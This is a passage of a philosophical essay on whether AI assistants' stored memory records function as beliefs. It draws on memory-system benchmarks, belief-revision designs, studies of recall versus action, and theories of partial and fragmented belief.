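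When an observation contradicts a conclusion by supporting a rival one, BeliefMem lowers the old conclusion's score to 0.25, whatever it was before. If the software took "Ana eats fish" from her salmon order, "Ana is vegetarian" would fall from 0.95 to 0.25 and the new conclusion would enter at between 0.7 and 0.9. Bayes' rule, on the numbers above, left her friend's confidence that she is vegetarian at 0.66. Taken literally, BeliefMem's rule always ranks the most recently supported conclusion first, as overwriting does, but it keeps the lower-ranked ones visible. The scores for one subject need not add up to 1, and Liao and colleagues describe them as confidence scores for ranking, not calibrated probabilities.

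Even so, the system did well in tests. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, agents with BeliefMem completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the next best memory. Keeping only the top conclusion for each subject reduced success to 28.7%, while keeping all the candidates but hiding their scores reduced it only to 51.8%, so most of the benefit on these tasks came from keeping the alternatives. Hiding the scores had a larger effect on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, lowering average overlap with the correct answers from 42.4 to 28.5.

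The household tasks are a weak test of revision, because the researchers filled the memory from expert demonstrations before the tasks began. In a more direct test, they found 102 badly mistaken records and gave the software ten updates for each, drawn at random from correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem ended with the correct conclusion ranked above the mistaken one nearly twice as often as a memory that stored single conclusions, and its successful corrections took 4.75 updates on average. This is fair evidence that keeping alternatives makes errors easier to undo. It doesn't show that the agent would have looked for the correcting observations itself, and a self-reinforcing error is harmful because it makes that search less likely.

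Singh's *Nous* follows Bayes' rule more closely. It stores a probability distribution for each attribute of each person or thing, such as Ana's diet. It also measures how surprising an observation is as −log₂ of its prior probability, so an event with a probability of 0.05 carries about 4.3 bits of surprise. The software's main record is of each change in the distribution, with the values before and after, the time and the supporting words, rather than the conclusion alone. This is much closer to keeping one's reasons, in Harman's sense, than storing a sentence on a list.

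Singh then tested whether the Bayesian part made any difference by replacing it with a rule that keeps the newest value, using three LoCoMo conversations with 385 questions. A language model grading the answers scored the simple rule slightly higher, at 72.5% against 69.6%, and the two were about equal on word overlap. He attributes this to people in these conversations mostly stating a fact once or changing it plainly, so that the latest value is usually right.

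The result seems to conflict with the findings of Liao and colleagues, whose system lost much of its accuracy on LoCoMo when they reduced its memory to single conclusions. Part of the explanation may be that Singh's simpler version could still list every value the software had ever seen. Removing that list hurt his system more than removing Bayes' rule did. Some of BeliefMem's advantage may likewise come from remembering more, though its worse performance with its scores hidden suggests that this isn't the only reason.

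The first version of *Nous* also used Bayes' rule in a flawed way, treating every observation as 99% reliable. If it held a 0.95 probability that Ana was vegetarian, with only one alternative, a single report that she eats fish would lower that probability to 0.16, which her friend reached only after two salmon orders. A Bayesian system that trusts everything it reads behaves much like one that overwrites its records, so Bayes' rule makes an agent cautious only if the agent has some idea of how reliable the evidence is.

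Singh therefore had a language model estimate the reliability of each statement from its wording. Confident statements averaged 0.95, and hedged ones, such as those with "maybe" or "I think", averaged 0.23. He wrote 60 short scenarios with conflicting or outdated statements and asked for the current value. The Bayesian memory answered all of them correctly except for one deliberately hostile group. Keeping the newest value gave 67%, and a capable language model that read every statement in order got 90%. In the hostile group, where the false statements were worded confidently and the true ones hesitantly, the Bayesian memory got none right and the newest-value rule got 42%.

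The perfect score is less informative than the contrast between the two experiments, because Singh built the scenarios so that confident statements were mostly true. He describes the result as a proof of mechanism on synthetic data. It is not yet known how often real users are confident and wrong, and wording is a poor guide to trust when someone has a motive to mislead. Still, the two experiments together make it plausible that weighing evidence helps when sources disagree and differ in reliability, and makes little difference when they don't. It would help with Ana's salmon order, which conflicts with what she has said and is only indirect evidence of what she eats.

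Exact revision is easier when an agent knows all the possibilities in advance. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues gave agents a hand-built record of where an object might be in a simulated house (*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, 2026). If the object is equally likely to be in any of ten cupboards, each cupboard starts with a probability of 0.1. After the agent finds the first one empty, the probability for each of the other nine rises to about 0.11. Agents that could consult these probabilities did better at their tasks. However, the record lasts for only one task, and nobody can list in advance everything that might be true of Ana.

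### Whose revision a background process makes

OpenAI's dreaming process changes a sentence about Singapore between conversations, and the next conversation may not show that anything has changed. *Supersede*, written in June 2026, describes Anthropic and Google as also running background processes that rewrite users' memories, although Anthropic has since replaced its process for most users. One might object that a system hasn't changed its mind when something else has changed its records.

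People's beliefs often shift without their noticing, so the fact that a record changes out of sight isn't a good reason to deny that it is revised as a belief is. Someone asked about a colleague on leave may find that she no longer expects him to come back, and be unable to say when she stopped expecting it. It also matters little that OpenAI's engineers designed the process, since nobody chooses how their own memory works.

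What the process responds to matters more, as three possible versions show. The first deletes any record after 90 days, which is like forgetting. The second responds only to the date, putting a sentence about a future trip into the past tense once the date has gone by, so it will report the trip even if it never happened. The third reads the user's chats, finds a remark in June that the conference has moved online, and writes that the trip did not take place. Only the third changes the record because of evidence about whether it is true, and it would have written something else if the evidence had been different. OpenAI's description, in which the process draws on many conversations to build up its picture of the user, fits the third version best, but the company hasn't published enough to show how reliably it works that way.

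It also matters that dreaming is part of the system. It reads the system's chats with Ana and writes the text that the system will use with her next, so it connects what the system has taken in with what it will do. An engineer who edited a line in the file would be acting on the system from outside, and so would Ana if she deleted a record. When dreaming changes a record, the system as a whole has revised its own records. But if the believer is the model alone, dreaming also acts from outside, because the network that answers Ana's next question receives the new sentence exactly as it received the old one.

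The background process may not have revised every record. If Ana still has an old saved memory that reads "Going to Singapore in July", the process may correct her profile but leave that memory unchanged. The model could then receive both the corrected profile and the old memory in the same context in September. A person can also hold an outdated belief alongside a newer one that contradicts it, but when somebody points out the conflict, she generally drops one of the two for good. An assistant that notices the conflict may answer Ana's question about dinner correctly but leave both records in storage, so the same conflict arises the next time she asks.

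## Whether stored records guide what the system says and does

A record can be accurate and up to date and still make no difference to what an assistant does. For example, an assistant might have "Ana is vegetarian" in storage and still book a steakhouse for her birthday. This mismatch matters to dispositionalists, who take belief to be a set of tendencies, but it matters to others too. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of inner representations and dispositions to act.

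A friend who knows that Ana is vegetarian acts on it without being asked. He checks the menu before booking a table, leaves gelatine sweets out of her birthday parcel, and stops the waiter who brings her the wrong soup. An assistant that tells Ana she is vegetarian when she asks what she eats has given much weaker evidence that it knows this.

### How a record can fail to have an effect

A stored record may fail to guide an assistant because the search doesn't retrieve it or because the model receives it and ignores it. Either failure can result in an assistant that repeats the record correctly when asked about it but doesn't act on it. Testers can detect this gap only by testing recall and action on the same fact. For example, the search may retrieve the record that a user is vegetarian when the user asks "Am I vegetarian?" but miss it when the user says "Plan a picnic for Saturday", because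 the second request doesn't contain the word "vegetarian".

Some invented figures show how the failures combine. Suppose that in one year Ana makes 100 requests to which her diet is relevant. The software retrieves the record for 80% of them, and the model uses it in 85% of those:

0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68

The assistant acts on Ana's diet in 68 of 100 cases. In 20 cases the model never receives the record, and in 12 it receives the record and ignores it. Flawless retrieval would raise the 68 to 85, and a model that never ignored a record would raise it to 80. Suppose that when Ana asks directly about her diet, the model receives the record 98% of the time and uses it in 99% of those cases. The assistant then answers correctly about 97 times in 100, and a test of recall alone would make its memory look almost perfect.

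Whether a failure counts against belief depends partly on its cause. If the search failed, a representationalist can say that the assistant had the belief but couldn't reach it. That explanation doesn't work if the stored sentence was in the context when the model chose the steakhouse.

### Recall and action tested on the same fact

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tests recall and action separately for 1,000 preferences, 20 for each of 50 invented users. Preferences here include medical conditions and emotional difficulties as well as tastes. In the recall test for a pollen allergy, the user asks, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the action test, the user asks for a location and packing list for a spring picnic without mentioning pollen. In the paper's illustration, an agent answers the first question correctly but then plans a spring outing as though the user had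 no allergy.

The researchers wrote each preference into the user's conversation history at three strengths:

- Explicit: the user says that pollen brings on hay fever every spring.
- Incidental: the user wants help polishing an email, which happens to mention sneezing and a meeting at a tea house instead of the park.
- Inferential: the user talks about watery eyes on windy days among the blossom and asks for tablets that won't cause sleepiness, but never uses the word "allergy".

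Each history also contained about 60 other pieces of conversation with the same user.

The 16 systems had five kinds of memory. Four language models received the whole history in their context. One system searched the history by keyword and three searched it by meaning. Four organised what they stored, for example by extracting separate facts, as Mem0 does, or by linking items in a graph. In the remaining four, the agent managed its own memory, deciding what to keep at hand or when to search. All 12 systems with search or memory software used the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, so that differences between them would come from their memory.

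GPT-5 graded the answers. For the action test, it compared each reply with one that the same model had written without any memory, and passed the reply only if it took the preference into account in a way that the other did not. The main result is the utilisation rate:

utilisation rate = preferences recalled and acted on / preferences recalled

Averaged over the three strengths, the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the full history, acted on only about two-thirds of what it could recall. GPT-4o-mini with the full history acted on 16.3%, and adding Mem0 raised this to 54.6%. The table covers only the explicit version, for health facts and for preferences the researchers class as neutral, such as enjoying quiet mornings with tea.

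| System | Health facts recalled | Of those, acted on | Neutral preferences recalled | Of those, acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full history | 85.8% | 10.1% | 80.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o, full history | 100.0% | 18.5% | 98.1% | 39.3% |
| Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini | 96.9% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, full history | 98.8% | 75.0% | 99.6% | 65.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, full history | 98.8% | 87.5% | 99.6% | 77.7% |

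GPT-4o-mini is the clearest case of a model that can recall a fact without acting on it. It acted on only a tenth of the health facts it recalled, and failed retrieval can't explain this because the whole history was in its context. When Mem0 gave the same model short extracted facts, the figure rose to 58%. This gives some support to the idea that a stored sentence can function as a belief, since the model acted on the extracted facts far more often than on facts left in the full conversation.

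The difference between GPT-4o-mini and Claude matters as much. Both received the same histories but used them very differently. Whether a text functions as a belief therefore depends heavily on the model that reads it, and a company could change whether it does by replacing the model, without changing any records.

Feng and colleagues conclude that systems make least use of health and emotional information, where failures could do most harm. This is true on average and for the systems built on GPT-4o-mini, but not for the two strongest models. Over all three strengths, Claude acted on 71.3% of the health facts it recalled and 57.1% of the neutral preferences, and Gemini on 61.8% and 51.6%. The neglect of health information seems to be a weakness of older or smaller models.

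Preferences mentioned incidentally were the hardest to recall, harder even than those the user only implied. Claude recalled 49.0% of the incidental preferences and 80.4% of the implied ones, while Mem0 recalled 30.9% and 52.3%. The researchers attribute this to the conversations with implied preferences staying close to the subject, whereas incidental details came up in conversations about something else. A person helping with another task might also miss such a detail.

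### Where the failures come from

To find the causes, Feng and colleagues took the 722 cases in which Mem0 had recalled a preference but failed to act on it, and repeated the action test with the original piece of conversation in the context. The model now acted correctly in 30.7% of the cases, and they attributed those failures to retrieval. When it still failed, they gave it a plain sentence such as "This user has a pollen allergy". This corrected another 53.0% of the cases, which they attributed to poor comprehension. In the last 16.2%, or 117 cases, the model still failed when given the plain sentence.

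Some of the failures counted as comprehension may have been failures of retrieval. Since Mem0 keeps extracted facts and had passed the recall test, it had probably stored the relevant fact in a usable form. When the model could use the plain sentence but not the raw conversation, the search for "spring picnic" may have failed to find the plain sentence already in storage. Either way, a clear statement was enough to change the reply in 605 of the 722 cases, even with a small model from 2024.

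An agent given the right record does not always act on it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how personal agents follow users' working preferences, reports that when researchers gave agents the correct records, the agents selected the right preference 96% of the time, up from 33% with no memory. The share of replies with a high score for behaviour rose only from 24% to 59%. In one case, the agent selected the right preference but still wrote the reply in the model's default manner.

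Some of what these tests count as failure may be harmless, or even sensible. Under the grading rule in *Know It, Act on It*, a picnic plan that packs antihistamines fails if the plan written without memory packed them too. In the action test for a user who enjoys virtual-reality games, the request is for advice on spending $600 on a gaming setup in a small studio flat, and good advice might well leave out the headset. *PairPref* (2026) examines this problem by keeping the user's preference and request the same and changing the situation, so that the preference sometimes no longer applies. If Ana wants a recipe for her father, who loves lamb, an assistant that suggests lamb hasn't forgotten her own preference. Ignoring an allergy is harder to justify than ignoring a hobby, so the health results are better evidence about belief.

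### OpenAI's scores and a test on real group chats

In OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% with the 2025 system and 82.8% with the 2026 system, according to The Decoder. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026.

The two 2026 figures don't measure a gap between knowing and acting. OpenAI's example of factual recall already tests use. A user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup" without naming the camera, and the assistant passes by recommending compatible equipment. The preferences category mixes constraints such as being vegetarian, facts that make local suggestions relevant, and instructions such as not to bring up Stan again. Such instructions are orders, so they aren't candidates for belief.

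OpenAI describes the tests through examples but doesn't disclose how many prompts it used, how it graded the answers, or whether the same language model answered for all three generations of memory. If the models changed too, some of the improvement may have nothing to do with memory. The scores make it believable that ChatGPT acts on its records much more often than it did in 2024, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the remaining failures came from missing information and how many from information the model had but didn't use.

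*One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 real group chats in which people had talked to a working assistant. In one chat, nine travellers agree to leave on 1 May and later move the departure to 30 April. Someone then asks the assistant to post a reminder about tickets and costs, without mentioning the date change. A good reply gives the new date, counts all nine travellers, and includes one traveller's preference for a window seat.

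In tests by Hu and colleagues, the best memory system scored higher than the same language model given the full chat on questions of recall (0.621 against 0.570), but much lower on requests for help (0.247 against 0.431). They scored recall by the share of facts recovered and help by a list of criteria with penalties, so a system's two scores aren't comparable. The reversal in rank still shows that the system that is better at reporting the past can be worse at acting on it.

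It also appears to conflict with Mem0's success. A likely explanation is that GPT-4o-mini makes poor use of a long history, so short extracts help it, while the newer models in the group chats could use the whole conversation and did worse with only extracts. Even with the full chat, the score was 0.303 on requests that depended on conflicting information, compared with 0.505 on those that depended on a single fact.

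### Attitudes that no record states

A system may also have tendencies that don't correspond to any record. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, had them complete a task, and then asked again with the text of the task still in the context. They measured stated belief by the side a model chose on a question, and behaviour by what it did in a related task, usually which software tool it picked. For example, saying that it supports veganism is a stated belief, and choosing a vegan restaurant is the matching behaviour.

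The researchers used four tasks. In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to answer a risky request. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's mind. The other two tasks involved no attempt to persuade. In one, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, and in the other, they searched the web and wrote a report. For both, the researchers compared the models' answers to 51 political questions before and after. The table shows how often stated beliefs changed, then how often behaviour changed. The persuasion column shows results from when the persuading model relied on supplying information.

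| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |

What the models said and what they did often changed at different rates. If the stated-view and behaviour rates for debate cover the same cases, Claude changed its action without changing its stated view in at least 15% of them, and GPT-5 changed its stated view without changing its action in at least 14%. In the persuasion task, stated views mostly changed in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. Some of the behavioural change may be inconsistency, since a model can pick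 a different tool the second time for no reason. Behaviour changed about as much after web research as after reading, even where stated beliefs changed much less.

A model that has read a long conservative book may therefore choose differently on gun control even though no sentence in the system states its view on guns. Geng and colleagues tested whether particular sentences were responsible. After Grok 4 read a selection of conservative books, its stated views shifted in 90% of cases. Blanking out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question left the figure at 90%. The researchers conclude that a text's broader framing causes the shift more than any specific information in it. But giving Grok only those 200 sentences also shifted its views in 90% of cases. As with Ana's diet and her flatmate's rule, where either record alone is enough, removing one source may leave the result unchanged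 even if that source matters. The 200 sentences may therefore have mattered a great deal in the full text too.

None of these shifts came from stored records. The researchers measured them immediately, within one context, and leave open how long they last. A new session with an empty context would start from the same weights, but persistent memory could change that by adding old text to the context. Suppose Ana has discussed factory farming with her assistant for months, and the software inserts parts of those chats whenever she asks about food or charities. The assistant might come to favour certain charities even though its storage contains only what Ana said and what it replied. Reading the records one at a time to list its beliefs would miss this tendency. Nobody has yet shown that ordinary stored memories produce shifts as large as ten rounds of persuasion did.

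### When belief is only partly there

If an assistant acts on Ana's diet in 68 of 100 relevant cases, someone who says it believes its record of her diet can point out that every tendency has exceptions. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), discusses a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin and doesn't warn the other skaters. If he can't see them, his silence is no evidence against his belief. But such excuses need limits, or they could rescue any claim about what somebody believes. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse that would make the generalisation useless.

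By that rule, "the search didn't find the record" is an acceptable excuse if it is rare. Someone who expects Claude to act on a plainly stated allergy will be right about seven times in eight, so it is useful to say that the system believes the user has the allergy. With GPT-4o-mini and the full history, the same expectation would be wrong nine times in ten, and if those failures were excused, ascribing the belief would not help predict what the system does.

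Schwitzgebel calls the states between these in-between belief. His example is Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. Ben still drives towards the bridge the next morning and again the day after. He also forgets that the new route goes past the dry cleaner's. It isn't quite right to say either that Ben believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel compares him to a computer that is stable except after a print job. To describe the computer accurately, we have to say when it crashes, and simply calling it stable or unstable is good enough only for particular purposes.

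In-between belief differs from being unsure. Using Ana's record 68% of the time does not make an assistant 68% confident that she is vegetarian. An unsure friend would hedge, or ask her before ordering. The assistant may recommend curry on Monday and steak on Tuesday, both without hesitation, so a single confidence level would not describe its behavior on either day.

Other philosophers, called intellectualists, would settle Ben's case by what he sincerely says, because they hold that endorsing a claim is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. Schwitzgebel (2017) disagrees, arguing in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that a person who fully believes something must also live by it. An intellectualist might say that GPT-4o-mini believes 86% of the plainly stated health facts, while Schwitzgebel would say that it fully believes very few.

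The case for intellectualism is weaker for an assistant than for a person. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, traces much of its appeal to the thought that belief is an intelligent state and that only language and conscious judgement are intelligent enough. Tamar Gendler likewise separates belief from what she calls alief, the habits and automatic reactions that can conflict with it. Ben turns the wheel out of habit, though his considered opinion is that the bridge is closed. An assistant's picnic plan isn't a habit of this kind, because the same model composes it in words, just as it composes the answer to a question about allergies. There is therefore no obvious reason to treat the answer as the assistant's real opinion and the plan as a reflex.

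### Fragments and working assumptions

The idea of in-between belief does little to explain why conduct is uneven. The theory of fragmented belief explains more. David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel, which can't all be true. He explained that his beliefs had been divided into fragments that guided him in different situations, so he never used all three together.

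Andy Egan (not the Egan who compared beliefs to genes) argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) that fragmented models of belief suit cases where information is available for some purposes but not others. He says work remains on how to build these models and how to judge whether a fragmented believer is rational. In *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), Bendaña and Mandelbaum add that readers who dislike calling such states beliefs may call them information, since anyone who thinks the mind processes stored information must still ask how the mind organises it.

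L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief, which he took to be a disposition to feel that something is true, from acceptance, a policy of using it as a premise. During a trial, a defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Michael Bratman stressed that acceptance can vary with the task. Someone planning building work may assume the highest estimate when working out whether he can afford it, but would still refuse to bet that the work will cost that much. His evidence is the same in both cases, but he has a practical reason to be cautious only when planning. For Bratman, belief depends on evidence and doesn't change with the task in this way.

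### Temporary chats and separate projects

ChatGPT's settings provide good test cases because they let a stored record affect some chats and not others. Before starting a temporary chat, a user can choose to leave it unpersonalised, so that it doesn't use existing memories. She can't change this once the chat has started. Suppose Ana asks for a dinner plan in such a chat, and the assistant suggests lamb. The record of her diet is still stored and will shape her next ordinary chat.

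This lapse alone is a poor reason to say that the assistant only half believes Ana is vegetarian. Schwitzgebel's rule excuses the lapse because it has a clear cause, Ana chose it, and anyone can predict when it will happen. There would be a better reason if ordinary chats failed as often and nobody could predict which ones.

Acceptance does not fit the temporary chat any better. The builder who assumes the highest estimate still has his real opinion about the cost and can report it if asked. In the unpersonalised chat, the model has no separate opinion about Ana's diet to report. It has received no information about her diet, so it suggests lamb as a stranger would.

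Project-only memory divides the storage more permanently. Chats in such a project can draw on one another but not on chats outside it, and outside chats can't draw on the project. Suppose Ana's catering project contains the remark that she is vegetarian, while a later chat outside it mentions that she has gone back to eating meat. The assistant plans meatless lunches inside the project and recommends lamb outside it. Each set of replies is internally consistent but conflicts with the other, and the system never brings the two remarks together. Lewis's account of fragmented belief describes this very well, provided that the project and the outside chats belong to a single believer.

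The comparison is imperfect because people can be reminded of what is in another fragment. A question about a map could have made Lewis bring his three beliefs together, and seeing the bridge reminds Ben of his email. But Ana can't retrieve a chat from outside the project by giving ChatGPT a hint inside it. She would have to state the fact again, because ChatGPT's access rule applies however important the missing information becomes.

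When memory is on, a locked chat can use Ana's regular memory, but new messages in it don't personalise her regular chats. If she mentions in a locked chat that she is pregnant, an ordinary chat may recommend a wine to go with dinner because it lacks that information. A discreet friend who had learned of the pregnancy in confidence wouldn't mention it either, but he would still believe she was pregnant and quietly suggest something else to drink.

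In an example of acceptance, Ana writes in her catering project, "For this menu, assume that every guest is vegetarian", and includes a guest list showing that two guests eat meat. A capable assistant should plan meals without meat but, if she asks whether all the guests are vegetarian, answer that two are not. It would plan from the assumption and answer from the evidence, even though both are in the same context. When a record only says "Ana is vegetarian", the assistant normally uses it as a premise and also reports it as true, so calling its attitude mere acceptance would require evidence that it can do one without the other.

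Some information should stay within one setting. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, a user in a personal session asks the agent to work on one task at a time, and agents with file memory carried the preference, without its context, into settings where it didn't belong. Ana's diet is different, because she is vegetarian both at home and at the office. A system that believed both facts would apply her diet everywhere and the working preference only where the user meant it. Keeping a record within one setting can therefore be a sign of understanding for the working preference, but of missing information for the diet.

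### Whether people do any better

People often forget things and act against what they believe. Someone who has known for years that a colleague is allergic to nuts may still bring a walnut cake to the office. If this lapse doesn't show that she lacked the belief, an assistant's lapses can't show that it lacks a belief either.

The reply succeeds against anyone who demands perfect conduct, but it proves less than its defenders may want. Schwitzgebel argues that frequent lapses make Ben's belief partial, and the same would be true of an assistant. It also matters when the lapses occur. People tend to slip through habit, tiredness or distraction, and seldom just because a request used the wrong words. Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini often recalled an allergy when the question mentioned allergies but failed to recall it when the question mentioned a picnic.

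A fair comparison with people would require giving them the same tests, which Feng and colleagues gave only to machines. People might not do well. Few who had helped a friend with an email months ago would remember that the friend avoided the park, let alone take that into account when planning a picnic. They would probably do far better with a close friend's serious allergy, because they would have had many reminders and some reason to care.

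Aaron Zimmerman suggests another way to compare them. He argues that a person like Ben hasn't acquired the false belief that the bridge is open, since he needs only a reminder that it is closed, not arguments. The sentence "This user has a pollen allergy" corrected most of Mem0's failures, but that doesn't show that the assistants pass this test, because the sentence supplies the fact and would have worked just as well on a system with no record of the allergy. A better test would be a hint that leaves the fact out. After the assistant suggests a meadow, the user could ask, "Is there anything about me that makes this a bad idea?" If the assistant then finds the record and moves the picnic indoors, it has done much the same as Ben does when he sees the bridge.

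## Which entity would hold the belief

When an assistant moves a picnic indoors because of a user's allergy, the user may say that it remembered. "It" could refer to the neural network, one run of the network on one request, the conversation, the whole system that serves her account, or the character she seems to be talking to. The user herself could also hold the belief, if she relies on the record as other people rely on their own memories. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call this the individuation problem and note that it arises even for someone who treats talk of AI minds as a useful fiction.

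### The model and a single run of it

The model does all the computing, and some attitudes seem to belong to it. Congdon mentions the Claude models' support for animal welfare, which appears to be a preference of the models in general. The information that chickpeas contain no meat is also the same for every user.

Records are different because they can contradict one another. Suppose Ana's assistant has the record "Ana is vegetarian", while her brother, who uses the same product, once told his assistant that she eats fish. When asked what to cook for Ana, the same network suggests curry to her flatmate, who is using Ana's account, and salmon to her brother, who is using his own. If the model believed whatever its users' records contained, it would believe both claims and many other contradictions. The network also doesn't change when Ana first mentions her diet, so it is hard to see how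 it could have acquired a belief at that moment. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers denies that we talk to the model for similar reasons. He argues that the model is an abstract object, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent character.

A single run is at least a concrete event. For a few seconds, some chips process the sentence about Ana's diet together with her question, and the result affects her dinner. But the run ends with the reply, and a standing belief has to last through a week in which Ana asks nothing, so a run could have at most an occurrent belief.

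The chips last longer, but they are no better a candidate for holding the belief. Successive replies in one conversation may come from machines in New York, Texas and California, while each machine also works on many other conversations. A machine in Texas that has just dealt with both Ana's curry and her brother's salmon doesn't seem to hold either belief.

### Conversations as threads of memory

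Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversation-based memory. He rules out the hardware because one conversation can use many machines. He then rules out a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, on any hardware, because the software can switch models mid-conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

He therefore defines a thread by what passes from one step to the next. In a passage that Congdon quotes, he calls one instance the successor of another if the software gives it the earlier instance's conversation history as context. A thread is a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. If Ana asks for a dinner plan at seven and for a shopping list two minutes later, a different model in a different state may write the list. The new instance still belongs to the same thread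 because it receives the whole exchange.

Chalmers (2025), in *Identity and Consciousness in Large Language Models*, compares such "thread-bound quasi-agents" with the television series *Severance*, in which a procedure divides employees' memories so that the "innie" remembers only the office and the "outie" only life outside it. Someone who thinks a person is a living body will count each employee as one person, while someone who thinks memory and other psychological links make a person may well count two. Chalmers leans towards the psychological view for both humans and AI. On that view, one network serving a million separate conversations gives rise to a million interlocutors, none of which remembers what the others heard.

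Memory shared across conversations complicates this. Suppose Ana mentions her diet in a chat on Monday, and on Thursday a new chat receives the record and suggests a curry. On a literal reading of Chalmers's definition, the Thursday chat does not continue Monday's thread, because the software passed on only one sentence, not the conversation history. The first thread stopped on Monday and the second began on Thursday, so no active thread holds the belief in between, although the record stays in storage.

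If the definition were loosened so that passing on any memory is enough, the threads would merge. Three chats on Monday may all add to the store, and every chat on Tuesday may draw on all three. Each chat then has several predecessors and several successors, and the only clear boundary around the whole network is Ana's account.

Suppose the innie in *Severance* could leave the outie a card to read every morning, saying that a certain colleague is vegetarian. One card would not make them one person, but if thousands arrived and the outie took them all for her own memories, it would be much harder to insist that they were two. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) use the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between psychological connectedness, which consists of direct links such as a memory or a persisting belief, and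 psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of those links. A reopened chat gives the model every word of the earlier conversation that fits into its context, while a record may give it only three words. Each of Ana's chats is therefore closely connected within itself and loosely connected to the others, and the chats become more connected to one another as the software stores more.

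### Whether a thread is a single believer

Beckmann and Butlin object to threads because much more than the words passes from one step of the model's processing to the next. A model processes text in small units called tokens, and for each one it computes internal vectors that later steps can use. In Llama 3 70B, a model at least 20 times smaller than the leading ones, 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers link the 101st token to the 100 before it, which makes 64,000 links. Some of these links seem to carry plans. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" was active before the line began.

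A different model can't use these vectors. If the software switches models after the words "His hunger", the new model receives the words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and may end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation has one mind after another, and prefer virtual instances to threads. When the same model moves to another server, it rereads the transcript and rebuilds almost exactly the same internal states, so they allow that a single mind may continue.

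On their view, Ana's Monday and Thursday chats would belong to different minds even if the model stayed the same, because only the text of the record passes between them. On Thursday the model reads "Ana is vegetarian" and presumably forms a representation much like Monday's, with the same content and the same use. That could be enough to continue the belief about her diet, but far too little to continue everything else that was going on in Monday's chat.

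Some versions of GPT-5 send different messages to different internal models, and Congdon expects that two companies' models could take turns producing single tokens and still write a coherent reply. He concludes that threads exist, if at all, only at the level of single tokens. But Chalmers's definition of a thread allows for changes of model, so the alternating reply would still be one thread. The example is more of a problem for the claim that a thread is one agent, since almost any arrangement that passes the text along would count as a thread.

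Congdon also observes that a single prompt can reverse a model's apparent beliefs, for example by asking it to play a villain. But a new role can change what the character wants without changing what it believes. A villain with access to the record about Ana would still know that she is vegetarian, and might serve her ham for that reason. Without the record, it could pick a food she avoids only by chance.

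Keeling and Street discuss Jonathan Birch's argument that only the text persists through a conversation. Birch compares the interlocutor to a series of doctors who see the same patient, each relying on the previous doctor's notes. Keeling and Street reply that two human doctors differ in their memories and dispositions, while two runs of the same model are functional duplicates. If the new doctor were an exact duplicate of the old one, it would be reasonable to say that the same psychology continued.

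Stored records are even more like medical notes than transcripts are, because both records and notes are short and selective. If a clinic has "allergic to penicillin" on a patient's file, any doctor on duty should avoid giving that patient penicillin, and people naturally say that the clinic knows about the allergy. But a doctor reads the note and comes to believe it, and part of the dispute is whether an assistant contains anything comparable to that doctor.

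### The system that serves an account

Of the candidates on the company's side, only the system behind Ana's account both has the record throughout the idle week and can use it afterwards. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) likewise treats an agent's memory as stored information that forms part of the agent's continuing identity, including its beliefs and commitments.

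Interpretationists have another reason to choose the system. Beckmann and Butlin say that Goldstein and Lederman look for entities whose behaviour we can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing things too finely. Suppose Ana has 300 chats with her assistant, and we can predict how it handles food in nearly all of them by assuming it believes she is vegetarian. Assuming instead that there are 300 believers that happen to agree would not improve the prediction.

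Claude's separate project memories make this harder, because an account with six projects could have seven stores. If one store merely lacks the record about Ana's diet, we can still describe a single believer that sometimes can't access what it knows. If the stores contradict one another on many subjects, treating them as seven smaller believers may predict the replies better. The boundaries between believers would then depend on what the stores contain and could move as they change, which is tolerable for software, though it would be odd for a person. Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single correct way to count believers.

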